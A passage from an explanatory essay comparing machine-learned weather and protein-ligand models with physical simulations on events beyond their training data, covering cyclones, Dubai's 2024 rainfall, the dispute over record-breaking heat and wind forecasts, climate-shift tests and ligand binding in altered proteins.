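g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f depends on latitude. At latitude 20° and 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires Z to rise by about 5 metres for each kilometre outwards. A wind of 100 metres per second requires about 21 metres. A network that used this relation could apply it to winds stronger than any in its data.

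FourCastNet's forecasts broke the relation within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre, and training on the full data made no clear difference. So even its good forecasts of strong cyclones did not come from learning this law accurately. This is good evidence against the structural view for FourCastNet, but its success across oceans counts against the idea that it only stores local patterns. The patchwork view fits both results.

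The experiment covers one fairly old design and one kind of storm. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models that forecast probabilities on 178 tropical cyclones. The two versions in operational use outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. This shows progress on cyclones, but the study did not repeat the experiment, which would require retraining the new models without strong storms.

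*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) includes a removal test for a network that generates rainfall patterns. Its training data excluded the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, yet it generated storms more extreme than any in that data. Producing extreme storms is easier than forecasting when one will occur, and the network was given each withheld storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to generate an extreme storm. Still, the result shows that a network can produce outputs outside the range of its training data.

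### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

A storm in April 2024 brought Dubai Airport 144 millimetres of rain, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how two learned models forecast the storm. In the ERA5 reanalysis, rainfall averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum there of 33.

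| Forecast | Peak 12-hour rainfall around Dubai |
|---|---|
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | below 33 mm |

Both models got the timing nearly right five days ahead, but only GraphCast forecast a record. Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways it could have done so. It could have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai to a stronger one, or it could have learned from storms of similar or greater strength in other regions and applied that to Dubai, which they call translocation.

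They favour translocation because the training data contained many storms of the same type, with at least as much rain, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. GraphCast also did badly on some of the heaviest rainfall in the hemisphere, for which there were fewer comparable examples. One such storm brought 90 millimetres to Florida in 12 hours in December 2023. If the network could extrapolate from weaker storms, it should have done better on these.

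The researchers also offered weaker evidence. They calculated which parts of the input affect GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai, and found some influence from as far away as the Atlantic and the Pacific. But a forecast can respond to today's weather over the Pacific even if the network learned nothing from past Pacific storms. Settling the matter would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which the researchers considered too expensive.

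The case also shows why "unprecedented" is ambiguous. The rain was far outside the local record but within the range of a global training set. A local record alone therefore doesn't establish that a case is outside a global model's training data, which matters when interpreting the studies of record-breaking weather. ECMWF's simulation also forecast the storm fairly accurately, so GraphCast's success was not unique to learned models.

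### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues systematically tested forecasts of record-breaking weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), first released in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each place and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

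In a comparison with the physical model HRES, three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) were mostly more accurate across all days. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made), and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The learned models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang described the models as behaving "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

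Two papers from October 2026 dispute this interpretation: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). Both object that the learned models Zhang and colleagues tested give a single number, and that training on squared error makes this number an average over possible outcomes.

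Suppose that, given Monday's weather, Friday's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39 °C. A network that always gives this forecast will never predict a record, although one occurs half the time. A good simulation would instead give 42 °C in about half of its runs.

This explains why such networks forecast too few records, but not why HRES also had smaller errors when records occurred. On the Fridays that reach 42 °C, the network always forecasts 3 degrees too low. A simulation run with no better information is exactly right half the time and 6 degrees too low the other half, so its average shortfall is also 3 degrees, but its root-mean-square error is 4.2 degrees, compared with 3 for the network. Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's low error on records to its being a single run instead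 of an average, but that cannot be the whole explanation. HRES must also have had better information, a tendency towards extremes, or an advantage from the data used to check it.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison using different data as the truth, and this choice changed the results for heat and cold. For heat and cold records in ERA5, two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5. HRES had the smallest errors when measured against ECMWF's own analysis, its estimate of the state of the atmosphere at the start of each HRES forecast. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues had checked the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against this analysis. They also checked versions of two learned models against the analysis, and HRES still had smaller errors, but that reference favours HRES. For wind, HRES had smaller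 errors on observed records whichever reference was used, so that part of the original finding is more secure.

### Forecasting the probability of a record

The October papers then compared ECMWF's ensemble with learned models that also produce ensembles.

| | Wessel and colleagues | Van Velthoven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned models | WeatherGen (the operational GenCast), WeatherNext 2 | ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini |
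| Variables, over land in 2022 | Heat | Heat, cold and wind |
| Record to beat | Highest value in 1979–2017 | Most extreme value in 1979–2021 |
| Lead times | 12 hours to 5 days | 2, 5, 7 and 10 days |
| Main reference | ECMWF's analysis | ERA5 |

One of their measures is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all cases, where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if a record occurs and 0.04 if it does not.

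Wessel and colleagues found that, for forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% lower than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction, fitted to ECMWF's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the share of records its ensemble missed in this way to between 9% and 16%. Many of these misses therefore came from forecasts that were too cool or too confident, which forecasters can correct without changing the simulation. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than the learned models.

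Measurements from 5,778 weather stations gave the same ranking with a smaller margin. In forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than ECMWF's ensemble and WeatherGen was 7% better. The station measurements matter because the two standard references differ on which records occurred. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier score than the learned models three days ahead, but a worse one three and a half days ahead.

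Some of these events may also not have been unprecedented for WeatherNext 2. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version in the public 2022 archive was trained on data through 2021. If Wessel and colleagues used that version, an event could break a 1979–2017 record and still be no hotter than days in the training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by using records through 2021.

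They also use a score that takes account of how far a forecast goes beyond the record. For a record r and an outcome x, it is

∫ᵣ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 when the outcome is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. For cold, the integral runs over values below the record. Lower scores are again better. The table shows how much the learned models improved on ECMWF's ensemble, with ERA5 as the reference.

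| | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat records, all four models | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold records, all four models | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |
| Wind records, three models | 16% to 19% | Still ahead |
| Wind records, GenCast-mini | 29% worse | Still worse |

For heat, the advantage two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62% when the researchers moved the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, with the standard deviation calculated from the year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum. On the strict deflationary view, skill should collapse as events move away from the data, so this looks like a serious failure of that prediction.

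The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Only 28 cases in 2022 were so extreme, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain also came from cases without a record, where forecasts score better by avoiding false alarms. That is valuable, but it is different from anticipating an unprecedented event. Suppose that records occur in 1% of cases. A forecaster who gives a probability of 50% when a record occurs and 10% otherwise has an average Brier score of 0.0124. Another who gives 40% and 5% has a better (lower) score of 0.0061, despite giving actual records a lower probability.

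WeatherNext 2 showed a similar pattern. About 99% of its improvement on heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored its full forecasts only on cases where a heat record fell, it did 3% worse than ECMWF's ensemble, and 18% worse on the 28 most extreme cases. Scoring only these cases favours a system that forecasts extremes too often, as ECMWF's did for extreme heat in this test. For extreme cold, however, all four learned models also did better on the events that occurred. When ECMWF's analysis was the reference, the three models trained on ERA5 generally lost their advantage at the heat record itself, although it mostly returned for more extreme heat.

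The replies therefore refute the general claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond local records, but leave open how well the models extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. In November, Messori and colleagues still concluded from 73 peer-reviewed comparisons that physical models do better on records, but they excluded preprints, and almost all the record tests they reviewed used learned models that give a single forecast. No one has yet systematically tested probabilistic models on record rainfall, and the October results cover one year. A new local record may also have precedents elsewhere, as Dubai's did, so a stronger test would count only events with nothing similar anywhere in the training data.

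### A changed climate

A warmer climate is a larger distribution shift than a new record in today's climate, because it can change the background conditions everywhere. No observations from such a climate exist, so researchers compare learned models with simulations. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) did this for the storm behind the 2017 emergency at California's Oroville Dam. It placed the storm in warmer future conditions and cooler past ones, and used a physical simulation as the reference for how the storm should change. In one learned model, almost all of the future change disappeared within 24 hours. In the past scenario, where the climate shift was smaller, the learned models also produced weaker changes than the simulation, especially over land.

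A more encouraging study by Rackow and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, found that short-term forecasts were relatively robust under climate change. However, errors may not have time to build up over a few days, and a good forecast from a warm starting state doesn't show that a model would produce the right climate over decades.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, tested whether a network could estimate how often rare heatwaves occur. They trained it on 100 years of output from a simple climate simulation, then compared its heatwaves over France and the American Midwest with those in 50,000 runs of the simulation. The network got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves expected about once a decade, which its training data should have included many times. The climate was the same throughout, so a change in climate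 did not cause the failure.

These tests use the simulation as the standard of correctness. They show whether a network reproduces the simulation's response, but the simulation may itself be wrong about a warmer world. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* treats it as an open question how learned models respond to climate conditions absent from their data.

### Molecules in altered proteins

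Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein, and a molecule that binds this way is called a ligand. Chemists can use either learned models or physical simulations to predict how a ligand binds. Recent networks such as AlphaFold 3 predict the shapes of the protein and ligand together. The older approach, docking, tries many positions for the ligand and calculates an approximate energy for each, with penalties for overlapping atoms.

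Masters and colleagues (2025) took a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, and replaced the amino acids around its binding pocket. One version used the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. Another used a bulky one, which filled the pocket. Either change should prevent normal binding, but the networks still mostly placed ATP in its original position, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

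The intervention had a predictable physical effect, but the networks' predictions hardly changed. This is what one would expect if they had learned where proteins like this one hold ATP but not why. The test is limited, though, because such networks return a structure for any protein and ligand they receive, and their training structures show successful binding, so they had little opportunity to learn what failed binding looks like. A docking program also returns a best position for a ligand that doesn't bind, but its energy calculation accounts for the lost contacts and the blocked space.

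Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) collected about 2,600 structures of proteins with ligands, released after the cutoff for the networks' training data, and compared each with the most similar training example. Accuracy fell as similarity decreased, and they concluded that the networks largely memorise how ligands sit in their pockets. Predictions were somewhat better for ligands that occur in many different pockets.

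This supports the deflationary prediction that errors grow with distance from the training data even where the rule holds, since the same chemistry governs familiar and unfamiliar pockets. But unfamiliar complexes may also be harder to predict in themselves, which could explain part of the decline. Running a docking program on the same structures helps to separate the two explanations, because its energy formula does not depend on how closely a complex resembles the networks' training data.

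### Where simulations fail too

Simulations also go wrong in unusual weather. Messori and colleagues describe a cold front that crossed the American High Plains in December 2022, when the temperature fell by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, operational simulations moved the front too slowly, while learned models predicted its timing and location better but did not reproduce the sudden drop. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature in ECMWF's analysis was higher than any member of its ensemble had forecast either 36 or 12 hours earlier. WeatherGen still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

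Such failures often come from a grid too coarse for the sharpest fronts, or from the submodels for thunderstorms and heat exchange near the ground. The equations of motion still apply when weather breaks a historical record, but a submodel tuned to past conditions may fail, as the formula for air resistance did for a heavier ball. Docking programs have the same weakness, because developers often fit the weights in their energy formulas to known complexes.

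The forecasts of learned models and simulations differ in degree. Each type of model is better for some variables, lead times and types of event, and the ranking can change with the data used to check it. But even when two forecasts are equally accurate, there is a difference of kind in where their support comes from. FourCastNet could no longer forecast strong cyclones when they were deleted from its ERA5 training data. If ECMWF tuned its simulation without those cyclones, some submodels might get worse, but the equations linking pressure and wind would stay the same.

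How much this difference matters depends on the event. A learned model may be just as good as a simulation at predicting a locally unprecedented storm if its data include many similar storms from elsewhere. If the data include none, there is a reason to trust the simulation that doesn't apply to the learned model, provided the outcome depends mainly on the simulation's equations and not on its tuned submodels.

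Forecasters can also combine learned models with physical simulations. Messori and colleagues report that during floods in northern China in July 2023, a regional simulation gave useful forecasts of rainfall above 400 millimetres 8.5 days ahead when it took the surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather. When it took the surrounding weather from another simulation, useful forecasts came only three days ahead. Lancelin and colleagues used their network to predict which runs of the climate simulation were heading towards a heatwave, then copied those runs and stopped less promising ones. With only 400 runs at a time, this gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves expected as rarely as once in 50,000 years. The frequencies the network produced on its own were wrong, but this method used the network only to select which runs to continue, and the simulation's equations produced the heatwaves.
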